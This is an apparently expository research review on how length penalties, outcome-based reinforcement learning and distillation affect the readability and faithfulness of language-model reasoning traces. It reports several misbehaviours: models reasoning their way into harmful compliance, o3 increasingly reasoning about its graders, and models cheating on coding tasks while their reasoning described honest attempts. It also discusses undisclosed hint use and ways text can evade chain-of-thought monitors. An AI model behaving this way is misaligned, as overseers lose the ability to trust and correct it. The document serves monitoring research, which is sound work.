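Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the losses. With shorter reasoning, the model may no longer have room to consider whether a request is harmful. Alternatively, the new training may have overwritten parts of the network that earlier safety training had shaped. In that case, any further training could have the same effect, whether or not it shortened the reasoning.

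The first explanation requires the model to use its reasoning to decide whether to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little sign of this in four open models, including Qwen3-8B. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The researchers also cut traces off after 20% of their length and sampled eight final responses from each. The eight were nearly always the same in whether they refused.

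Some traces did appear to deliberate, leaning first towards refusal and then towards compliance, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these shifts had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3-8B more inclined to comply with both harmful and harmless requests. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model became less safe because it had less room to think. However, the prompts were much harder than HarmBench's, and Ri and colleagues did not test compressed models.

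The second explanation has stronger evidence. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models trained to reason on mathematics, code or similar material with no harmful content. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests on one benchmark. Afterwards, they complied with 60% to 95%. This kind of training usually makes reasoning longer, so a loss of text can't have caused the increase.

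The models often reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional testing defences. In more than 85% of such cases, they had already recognised in their reasoning that the request was harmful, which a monitor reading the chain of thought could have seen.

Not all training has this effect. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, with rewards for correctness, left safety intact in models from the Qwen2.5 family. Their theoretical explanation is that such training makes a kind of response more common the more often it succeeds, so the share of safe responses stays the same if success is unrelated to safety. If the reward also depends on length, length must be unrelated to safety too. L1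 may not have met that condition, for instance if its refusals were longer than its compliant answers. But Yong and Bach found large losses of safety even in some models trained only with reinforcement learning, so rewarding correctness alone doesn't guarantee safety.

Zeng and colleagues' result for the instruction "Be concise." fits neither explanation well. The instruction involved no training, so it can't have overwritten anything, and it made HarmBench responses longer. Yet 23 fewer responses were safe, though chance could account for a drop that small. Overwriting could explain the Thinkless result, but lost deliberation is a poor fit, because the training lengthened the model's HarmBench responses by about 40% while safety fell by 3 points. Training that shortens reasoning on mathematics evidently doesn't always shorten it elsewhere.

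Zeng and colleagues compared each shortened model only with the model before any extra training. To separate the explanations, researchers could train Qwen3-8B on L1's mathematics problems without the length term and compare it with the L1 models. Retraining seems the likelier cause of most of L1's loss, since Qwen3-8B seems to settle on refusal or compliance early and benign training has weakened refusals in other models. The loss isn't inevitable, since the re-analysis of Arora and Zanette's penalty found almost no change in how often penalised models complied with requests involving fraud or deception.

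### Length penalties in released models

Developers also penalise length when training models for release. Moonshot AI reportedly penalised it so heavily in training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning runs to one paragraph at most. Hou and colleagues note that an earlier Kimi model was also trained with a length penalty.

Other disclosures describe gentler or more adjustable penalties. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, describes training with L1's own rewards. The developers used L1-Exact for about 300 steps and L1-Max for about 100, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives the reward for a successful attempt as

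R = 1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N,

where n is the number of tokens the model writes, N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. The count includes reasoning, visible output and commands to tools. Within the allowance, a sentence that helps only an overseer costs nothing. Beyond it, each extra token costs less as the response gets longer. At 10,000 tokens, a 15-token disclosure would reduce the reward by about 0.0015α.

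The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a linear length penalty combined with a reasoning-effort setting. The developers varied the setting during training so that the model learned to adapt the length of its responses to the request. The penalty did not make responses steadily shorter. Median length varied by at most a third while the mixture of training tasks stayed the same, and it shifted more when the developers moved to longer tasks.

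These examples don't show how common length penalties are, because many developers of open models publish nothing about how strongly they optimise the chain of thought. Zeng and colleagues' results also don't show that the released models are less safe. HyperCLOVA X THINK was trained with the rewards that did worst on HarmBench, but a developer can add safety training before, during or after the stage that shortens reasoning. Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples of safe reasoning to raise one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate above 95%. Such training can repair refusals, but it would not restore any reasoning that monitors relied on before it was cut.

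## What happens to reasoning when length is not penalised

If reasoning becomes less useful to overseers even without a length penalty, length penalties can't be the only cause. The simplest comparison is training that rewards only a correct answer in the right format. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models this way and measured monitorability during training. It usually rose early and then changed little, and the size of the rise depended on the training tasks.

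### Early gains that level off

The models were Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, both of which already wrote long chains of thought. The reward was

reward = correctness + 0.1 × format,

where the format term checks that the reasoning and the answer appear in their proper places. Each main run lasted 800 steps. The tasks were maths, code, science or instruction following, in which a program checks whether the response obeys explicit constraints. Xiong and colleagues also trained on mixtures of these.

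They tested the models with misleading hints and scored them by g-mean squared. The gains below are averages for both models on science, code, medical and general-knowledge questions.

| Training tasks | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Maths, code and science | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
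| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between the columns comes partly from how the gains are calculated. The early gain uses the best score from the first 300 steps, and the later gain is measured from that peak. Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the early gain and reduces the later one.

The averages also hide some losses. After training on science without a length penalty, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. It also did much worse on a test that gives the model a reason to hide dangerous knowledge.

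Instruction-following tasks helped even when they came late in training. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds of task, then for 600 on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 when trained without instruction-following tasks, and the smaller model's was 0.566, compared with 0.420. Some of the difference could be due to longer training, since these models had 1,200 steps instead of 800. Skill at following instructions doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because among models trained without these tasks, the better instruction followers were no more monitorable, and sometimes less.

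After training on instruction following alone, the smaller model became more monitorable but substantially worse at its other tasks, so monitorability did not simply follow capability.

### What the score may be picking up

Xiong and colleagues looked for internal changes that accompanied the gains. One was a fall in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

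where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, H is about 0.47 bits. Versions of a model with lower entropy were usually more monitorable, and for the smaller model on medical questions the correlation was −0.82. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training narrows the model's reasoning to a few regular patterns, which are easier to monitor. But training changes many things at once, so two quantities that both move with it can correlate without one causing the other.

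More monitorable versions also gave more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. Attention is the weight that the network gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. These versions tended to give less attention to their reasoning while answering. This is a reason for caution about the test, because the hints are in the prompt. A model that attends closely to the prompt may mention a hint more often even if its answer depends no more on its written reasoning.

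Xiong and colleagues also altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and recorded whether the answer changed to match. Versions of Qwen3-4B that did well on the hint test generally did well on this one too, so the early gains are probably more than an artefact of attention to the prompt, at least for that model. The two tests agreed less consistently for the smaller model.

### A looser limit, and lower scores

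The main runs did limit length, to 4,096 tokens per response. A response cut off before it reaches an answer can't earn the reward for correctness, so the limit mildly favours shorter reasoning. Xiong and colleagues tested looser limits on the smaller model, training it on maths for 400 steps at each setting. Its average monitorability score was 0.36 with the usual limit, 0.34 with 6,144 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192, although it solved slightly more problems with the looser limits. The drop was largest on code, from 0.47 to 0.30, and negligible on general questions.

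Their explanation is that extra room encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning, which is harder to monitor. A result from one small model can't establish that, but its direction is the opposite of what the efficiency hypothesis predicts. It agrees with the re-analysis of Arora and Zanette's models, in which shorter reasoning was more often faithful.

The difficulty of the training problems affected monitorability more than the limit did. With the usual limit, the model scored 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 on a mixture and 0.21 on hard ones. It seldom solved the hard problems, so it got few rewards to learn from. Both models were also less monitorable when the test questions were harder. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a model unable to work out a hard answer relies on the hint without explaining how. If so, the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning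 doesn't apply when the prompt offers an easier way to an answer.

### Text that stays because the answer was right

Without a length penalty, a correct attempt earns the same reward whether it takes 500 tokens or 5,000. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that training can then reinforce long, cluttered attempts if they pass the tests. The algorithm doesn't separate the sentences that led to success from the rest, so it makes everything in the attempt a little more likely, including digressions.

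*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards only for correctness and format, and located the sentence in each trace where the right answer first appeared. During training, words associated with checking became more common both before that sentence, where checking may help, and after it, so the model was learning to keep verifying answers it already had.

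A model can keep writing out a chain of thought that it no longer uses. In an informal experiment discussed on LessWrong, an online forum, researchers trained a model to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as the applicant's nationality. The model still wrote out its reasoning after training, but when the researchers made it answer immediately, its decisions were mostly the same. Some LessWrong contributors call such text vestigial, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

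A length penalty would probably remove much of the reasoning a model no longer needs. Overseers might then lose useful evidence, since this leftover reasoning can show what the model once had to think about. Some safety researchers want models to ramble, because a model that learns to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion. Others reply that rambling gives a model more room to hide a message.

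### A finding that depended on the host

Leftover text is still readable, but some models produce text that isn't. The 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 reasoning models and attributed illegible reasoning to reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. R1 was an important case because DeepSeek apparently trained it without a length penalty.

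The R1 test used 100 difficult science questions, with three responses to each. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. The average was 4.3, and a fifth of the traces scored 7 or more. All the responses came from Targon, one of the outside companies that run open models like R1 on their own servers. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, repeated the test through another host, Novita. The average fell to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5.

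Novita's R1 also gave better answers, getting 29% wrong compared with 40% for Targon's. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, Targon's R1 got 78% wrong and Novita's got 48% wrong. The most likely explanation is that Targon had set the model up badly, and that most of R1's illegibility therefore came from how it was run rather than from its training. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so nobody can check either host against an official version.

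The paper's author, who posts as Jozdien, found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jozdien still thinks two other results are interesting. Models became less accurate when they had only the legible parts of their reasoning to work from, which suggests that they were using the rest. But legibility hardly correlated with success across 100 fresh responses to each of 100 questions. On many individual questions, the more legible responses did either better or worse, but these differences largely cancelled out across questions.

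The two results are compatible. Illegible text might help a model more than no text would, but no more than readable text would. The text may also have been less useful than the fall in accuracy suggests. Jozdien has noted elsewhere that deleting words a model normally writes puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could harm its answers even if the words had no function.

### Shorthand, leftovers or drift

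*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text and what we would expect to see from each. Three are most relevant here.

The strange text could be a dense shorthand that helps the model solve problems, in which case deleting it should hurt performance badly. It could instead be left over from successful attempts in which it happened to appear, and deleting it should then do little harm. Or the model's language may drift at random, without any benefit, because nothing keeps it stable. If so, keeping the model to ordinary language should not hurt performance.

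DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, to stop it from mixing them, and performance fell slightly. This is some evidence against pure drift. Evidence from Meta favours the leftovers explanation. In a report on one of its coding models, Meta said that gibberish usually lowers rewards and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later when some attempts containing it succeed.

1a3orn also considers whether models use strange words to hide their intentions, and finds little support for the idea. On science puzzles, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, used the word "marinade" about 8,300 times as often as people do. On tests of its alignment, it used the word about 6,900 times as often. If the purpose were concealment, the rate should be higher on the alignment tests, where the model has more to hide.

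Another suggestion is that nonsense text helps a model escape an unproductive line of thought. In one trace, o3 repeated a few words over and over, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returned to the task. If such text does help, training will reinforce it. The causes could also act in turn, with text that first appeared by accident becoming useful later.

A length penalty should encourage real shorthand, tend to remove leftovers, and have no particular effect on drift. But shorter words don't always mean fewer tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty, and late in long traces the model drops verbs and abbreviates names. It turns "Dog" into "Dg", for example, even though "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. A LessWrong contributor found that one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The model may be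 imitating people's hurried notes more than saving tokens.

### The dispute over o3

Some of the strangest published reasoning comes from o3, which sometimes wrote passages such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". People on LessWrong who have read many such traces disagree about whether other models will start to reason like this.

One side expects reinforcement learning to change a model's language unless the developer intervenes. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, supports this view with evidence from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. At first the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever was judging its work. A monitor could easily miss this because the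 words are ordinary English, and the researchers needed extensive manual reading to find them.

The same model increasingly reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen. The researchers checked whether this was just because it wrote more. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, the share of traces with such reasoning rose steadily while trace length stayed roughly constant.

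The other side sees o3 as an exception. They point out that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models reason in language much closer to ordinary English, although some are more capable than o3 and have probably had more reinforcement learning. If strange language improved reasoning, the most capable models should use more of it. Later OpenAI models share some of o3's odd vocabulary, but they may have learned it from o3's traces.

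Part of the dispute has narrowed because the long runs of repeated nonsense turned out to be much rarer in o3 before its safety training than in the finished model. This suggests that training for capabilities shifted the meanings of words, while something in the safety training produced most of the repetition. Neither finding is evidence that a length penalty caused these changes.

Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI penalised length when it trained o3, so the model can't be used as an example of what happens without a length penalty. One researcher who studied checkpoints from o3's training assumes that all the developers use length penalties in some form.

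Models that write clearly are no easier to draw conclusions from, because developers may have trained their reasoning to be readable. According to participants in the debate, Anthropic directly rewarded the reasoning of its Claude models until Claude 4.5, and later models learned from the earlier ones' traces. A readable Claude trace is therefore weak evidence that reasoning stays readable by default. The small open models that Xiong and colleagues trained are better evidence of how rewards affect reasoning, though they are far less capable.

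### The length that gives the best answers

Rewarding accuracy can favour shorter reasoning even without a length penalty. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Is Less* that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. The best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability. They attribute this to errors accumulating over successive steps.

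A simplified calculation shows how that could work. Suppose a model of capability C divides a task of difficulty T into k steps. Each step carries a fixed risk e of a slip, plus a risk that grows with how much the model attempts at once, say (T/(Ck))². When these risks are small, the total risk of error is about

ke + T²/(C²k).

More steps raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when

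k = T / (C√e).

With T and C both equal to 1 and e at 1%, the best number of steps is 10, and the risk of error is about 20%. If the model's capability, C, doubles, the best number falls to 5, with a risk of about 10%, while using 10 steps would give a risk of 12.5%. A reward for correct answers alone would then favour the shorter reasoning, even without a length penalty.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory. In its formula, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to the number of the task's dimensions that the network can represent internally, so a model that represents twice as many does best with half as many steps.

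*Critical Thinking* (2025) also found a best length for each combination of task and model. That length was greater for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason than for ordinary instruction-following models, which complicates the claim about capability. The calculation above allows for this, because if training makes each step more reliable, e falls and the best number of steps rises. Cutting e from 1% to 0.25% would double it. Improvement in a model therefore favours shorter reasoning if the model can do more in each step, but longer reasoning if it makes fewer errors per step.

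Comparing traces of different lengths can mislead, because a model often writes more when its reasoning has gone wrong. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several responses to the same question was right more often than a random one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points on maths benchmarks for almost all the models. The longest was right less often. Differences between questions can't explain this result, but faulty reasoning may still have caused the extra length.

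Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, come closer to testing the effect of length itself. They trained three small models with several ways of controlling length, including Arora and Zanette's penalty, and kept the rest of the setup the same. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right while averaging about 6,600 tokens. Without a length penalty, it averaged over 12,000 tokens and got 19.5% right.

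Yet when Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and took the most common answer, that answer kept getting more accurate as the responses grew longer. Longer reasoning also made the model's individual answers vary more.

Suppose a model that reasons briefly gets one problem right 90% of the time. On another, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. Its average accuracy is 60%, but its most common answer is right on only one of the two problems. With longer reasoning, it might be right 60% of the time on the first problem and 50% on the second, with its wrong answers spread over many values. Its average accuracy falls to 55%, but its most common answer is right on both problems. A training reward that scores each attempt separately would favour the short reasoning.

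Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best reasoning length, however. Wu and colleagues report that it moves models towards that length, but when Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base without a length penalty, its reasoning grew well past it. Training for correctness tends to make reasoning longer. Rewarding accuracy can also favour shorter reasoning, but so far this effect has been too weak to replace length penalties.

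Even when length is not penalised, the pressure to leave out reasoning steps could become stronger as models learn to do more in a single pass. Once a model can combine two intermediate steps internally with less risk of error than writing both out, training for accuracy alone will favour the version with less for an overseer to read. A sentence admitting the use of a hint is less likely to be removed this way, because it doesn't usually cause mistakes and a reward for accuracy therefore creates little direct pressure against it.

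## Distillation, and reasoning trained out of the text

Developers use the word "distillation" for two practices that have opposite effects on what an overseer can read. In one, a model (the student) learns to imitate the written reasoning of another model (the teacher), so some written reasoning remains. In the other, training removes the written steps, and the student learns to reach the same answers by internal computation. Both save money even without a length penalty, because a small student costs less to run than its teacher, and a model that writes no steps answers sooner.

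### What a student copies

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual method for distilling written reasoning. The teacher model works through problems with known answers, the developer discards the traces that end in a wrong answer, and the student model learns to predict the remaining traces token by token. Before training the student, developers often have another model correct the grammar and put the steps into a consistent format, according to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025).

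Every token in a chosen trace contributes to the student's training, whether or not it helped the teacher find the answer. If the trace includes an admission that the teacher used a hint, the student learns to write such admissions. Under a length penalty, the same sentence only lowers the score. The developer's choice of traces therefore determines what reasoning the student learns to write, as the reward does in reinforcement learning.

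Choosing short traces selects only weakly against any one sentence. Suppose a developer samples two correct traces per problem and keeps the shorter. If trace lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, a trace with an extra 15-token disclosure is still the shorter one about 49.6% of the time. The rule selects much more strongly against habits that add a lot of text, such as rechecking. A model that edits the traces could remove more disclosures, because it can delete a single sentence and keep everything else.

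Student models easily pick up habits of expression. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained several models on 800 traces rich in statements of uncertainty. Some of them picked up the habit and improved their scores on competition maths by up to 2.6 times. Students also copy a teacher's wordiness without learning when to use it. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), distilled models used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the models they started from. Earlier work summarised in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) found that small students learn better from short solutions and deteriorate sharply when trained on even a few long ones, which is a further reason to give them short traces.

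The filter for correct answers can let through reasoning that only looks like a derivation. If the teacher sees the answer before it writes, it tends to state the answer early and then justify it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on such traces with students trained on traces that the teacher wrote without seeing the answer. Students trained on the answer-conditioned traces scored 16.2 percentage points lower on MATH-500. Telling the teacher to derive the answer before stating it recovered about two-thirds of the loss. In this case, developers who want accuracy and overseers who want honest working both benefit from avoiding traces that rationalise a known answer.

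### Traces that have to teach

A weaker model can't learn much from a stronger model's reasoning trace if the trace skips the steps the weaker model most needs. A developer who plans to distil the stronger model into a weaker one therefore has a commercial reason to keep its reasoning complete, even if shorter reasoning would work just as well for the stronger model itself.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, measured how well reasoning serves this purpose. They collected about 90,000 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and word puzzles. For each trace that reached the right answer, they showed a weaker model progressively longer portions from the beginning and let it finish the problem. Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these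 stopping points:

transfer utility = (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(m)) / m,

where f(k) is its accuracy after it has seen k of m portions. Suppose a weak model gets 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of problems right after seeing one, two, three and four quarters of a teacher's traces. The teacher's transfer utility is 61%. If another teacher leaves out the crucial steps until the answer appears at the end, the figures might be 10%, 10%, 10% and 95%, for a transfer utility of 31%.

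A teacher that stated the answer in its first line would also score well. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second-order score, which is high when the points at which the weak model first succeeds are spread evenly over the trace. The table gives the ranks of five of the 12 models, where 1 is the shortest or best.

| Model | Accuracy | Brevity | Transfer utility | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
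| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 51% | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano | 49% | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The least accurate model was the best teacher, and the most accurate model ranked near the bottom. Models with shorter traces also tended to be worse teachers. The smaller Gemma model's traces had a median of 602 tokens and ranked ninth for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning's had a median of 4,931 and ranked second.

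Both patterns are weak. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.47, and the published ranks give the same figure for brevity and transfer utility. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in eight. R1 did well on both accuracy and transfer utility. Llama-Nemotron-Nano ranked first for transfer utility with fairly short traces, but last for evenness, so its traces may have revealed the answers early.

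The ranking may also place weak teachers too high. It counts only the problems that each teacher solved, and a teacher that solves half the problems has probably solved the easier half, on which a weak model needs less help. Comparing the teachers on problems that all of them solved would remove this advantage. Roytburg and colleagues assembled 902 such problems, but used them to test whether reward models, which are networks trained to score responses as people would, give higher scores to traces that teach better. For individual traces, the correlation between score and teaching value was close to zero, so scoring responses this way would not protect teachable reasoning from pressure to shorten it.

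Reasoning that helps a weak model learn may also help it check another model's work. The conference abstract on this research, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, reports that transfer utility predicts how well weak monitors verify step-by-step reasoning in maths and logic, though it is less predictive for reasoning that depends on facts.

Distillation is less certain to keep traces readable in practice. The weak models in this experiment read the traces in their prompts and were not trained on them. A trace that suits one student may not suit another, which is why *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests each combination of student and trace separately. The argument also fails when teacher and student are the same model. TokenSkip trains a model on its own reasoning with words deleted, and that student does not need every step spelled out. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found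 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that training on model-written text can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which may be a different problem.

### Whether faithfulness carries over

The most direct test would give a teacher and its student the same hints and compare how often each discloses using them. The existing evidence is less direct. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran hint tests on 12 open models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did, so a student's smaller size need not make it less faithful. But none of these models was distilled from another in the set.

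In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three models distilled from R1 with models trained to reason by reinforcement learning and with ordinary chat models. They asked each model for an answer before and after it reasoned, mostly on common-sense and analytical questions. The distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 24% for the reinforcement-learning models and 25% for the chat models. They were also less certain at the start. The distilled models seem to depend on their written reasoning more than the others do, which should partly protect that reasoning from a length penalty.

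A model may need its reasoning text to reach an answer and still leave out what influenced that answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a professor's opinion or metadata to the prompt as a cue, then measured the probability of the suggested answer after each reasoning step. In the two smaller students, the probability often rose during the reasoning even when the text never mentioned the cue. Zaman and Srivastava similarly found that reasoning could help produce an answer without mentioning the hint behind it when they separated the hint's direct and indirect effects.

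Distillation can also weaken the link between an answer and the evidence for it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, gave models questions about scientific papers, then changed the one fact in the paper that determined the answer. For instance, they might change the number of sentences a system was trained on from 10,000 to 20,000. If a model that first answered correctly gives the same answer after the change, they call this evidence bypass.

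They compared two ways of distilling a larger model into Qwen3-4B. One was the usual method, with a filter for correct answers. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own responses and is trained to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, altered paper | Evidence bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
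| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Filtered traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |

Both students became more accurate on the original papers and less responsive to the altered ones. Each model's bypass rate includes only the questions it first got right, so the rates cover slightly different questions. Accuracy on the altered papers, which isn't restricted this way, also fell. On-policy distillation added about 20 points of bypass on the questions where the untrained student already leaned most strongly towards the original answer, and about 5 points where it leaned least. In ordinary training examples, remembering the answer and reading the paper lead to the same response, so the student can learn to rely on memory as a shortcut instead of reading, without losing reward.

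The effect depends on what the teacher is shown. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher the exact passage that settled each question, bypass fell to 14.8% and accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6%. Separately, training students on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy that standard on-policy distillation had lost on altered papers.

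These experiments tested the answers and the claims in them, but not whether the reasoning showed that the model was relying on memory. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) comes closer by checking individual steps in medical reasoning. After distillation, the student model gave more correct answers, but its steps were less factually reliable. Its expressions of doubt did not reflect this decline, so a reader who relied on them would have trusted the model too much.

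On-policy distillation might also make reasoning misleading by holding its wording in place while the model's behaviour changes. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute observed this with a related technique in a preliminary investigation from June 2026. The technique penalises a model for drifting from the original model's word probabilities. They trained open models on coding tasks that were almost impossible to solve honestly but easy to cheat on. With the penalty, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning still described honest attempts. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch. They suggest that on-policy distillation could put similar pressure on the reasoning, but did not test this.

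A developer can use the same tools to make disclosure more common. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a copy of a model private instructions to explain what role any planted hint or pressure played in its decision, including when it played none. They screened the resulting traces and trained the original model on them without the instructions. Monitorability rose for all three models they tested, by 2 to 19 points out of 100 depending on the model and the monitor.

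Fu and colleagues scored the results in two ways, because the correction for answers that would have matched the hint anyway gives only a best case. In the earlier example, where hints caused at least 75% of the hinted answers and 30% of the traces mentioned the hint, the best case was that the model disclosed the hint in 40% of the answers it had caused. If as many of the mentions as possible came from the other answers, the model did so in only

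(0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.75 ≈ 7%.

The training improved both scores in every case, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have taught models to write more clearly about hints without making their accounts more accurate.

### Multiplication without the working

The other kind of distillation uses written steps only as a temporary aid in training. An early version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a network to imitate the internal states of a teacher model that had written out its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a simpler method that worked better, called stepwise internalisation. Its results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they remain an unusually clear demonstration of reasoning moving out of the text.

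For 12 × 34, the written working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. Deng and colleagues wrote the digits in reverse, which makes them easier to predict, so the model first learned to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" followed by the answer, "8 0 4". Next they deleted the first token of the working and trained the model to go from the question straight to "4 + 0 6 3" and the answer. They kept deleting tokens from the left until the model had to write the answer immediately. This resembles genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first appeared only in response to the environment comes to appear without that trigger.

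They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. Speeds are relative to a model that never writes any working.

| Digits | Tokens of working | Written working | Never shown working | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 100%, speed 0.17 | 29% | 100%, speed 1.02 |
| 5 × 5 | 74 | 100%, speed 0.14 | 1% | 95%, speed 1.00 |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 100%, speed 0.12 | 0% | 95%, speed 1.00 |
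| 9 × 9 | 246 | 100%, speed 0.09 | 0% | 99%, speed 1.00 |

On the largest multiplication problems, the model left out 246 tokens of intermediate steps, answered 11 times faster and lost one percentage point of accuracy. An overseer could no longer have checked the partial products, because the model had stopped writing them out.

The gradual schedule was essential. The same network learned almost nothing about five-digit multiplication when trained only on questions and answers. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data worked worse than deleting 8. Each deletion destabilised the training, so Deng and colleagues reset part of the training algorithm each time and occasionally removed a few extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage.

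A length penalty might have a similar effect by accident, since it also favours slightly less text at each stage. But stepwise internalisation took a lot of training on one narrow task. Removing the working for multiplication of two 7-digit numbers, at 8 tokens per pass, takes about 19 passes through 808,000 examples, or roughly 15 million examples counting repeats. Arora and Zanette's penalised training used 25,600 attempts at varied problems, so their models are less likely to have learned to do the missing steps internally.

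The method also has limits that fit the argument from necessity. GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the working for multiplying two 11-digit numbers, but with part of the working removed it still got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as with full working. On school word problems, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalising them and 38% without ever seeing them. Phi-3 scored 74%, 31% and 28%, so it lost almost all the benefit of the reasoning when the text was removed.

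### Replacing words with internal states

Stepwise internalisation leaves the model only one pass through the network before it begins its answer. Other methods keep the extra passes but don't write out the reasoning. COCONUT, described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), feeds the numbers computed at the end of one pass into the next, in place of a written token.

CODI, a method from 2025, teaches a model to do this by distillation. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) explain in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* that one network plays both teacher and student. As teacher, it writes out its steps before the answer, and as student it runs through six internal states instead. Training rewards correct answers from both and pulls the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's. A variant called SIM-CoT also trains a separate network, a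 decoder, to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding state.

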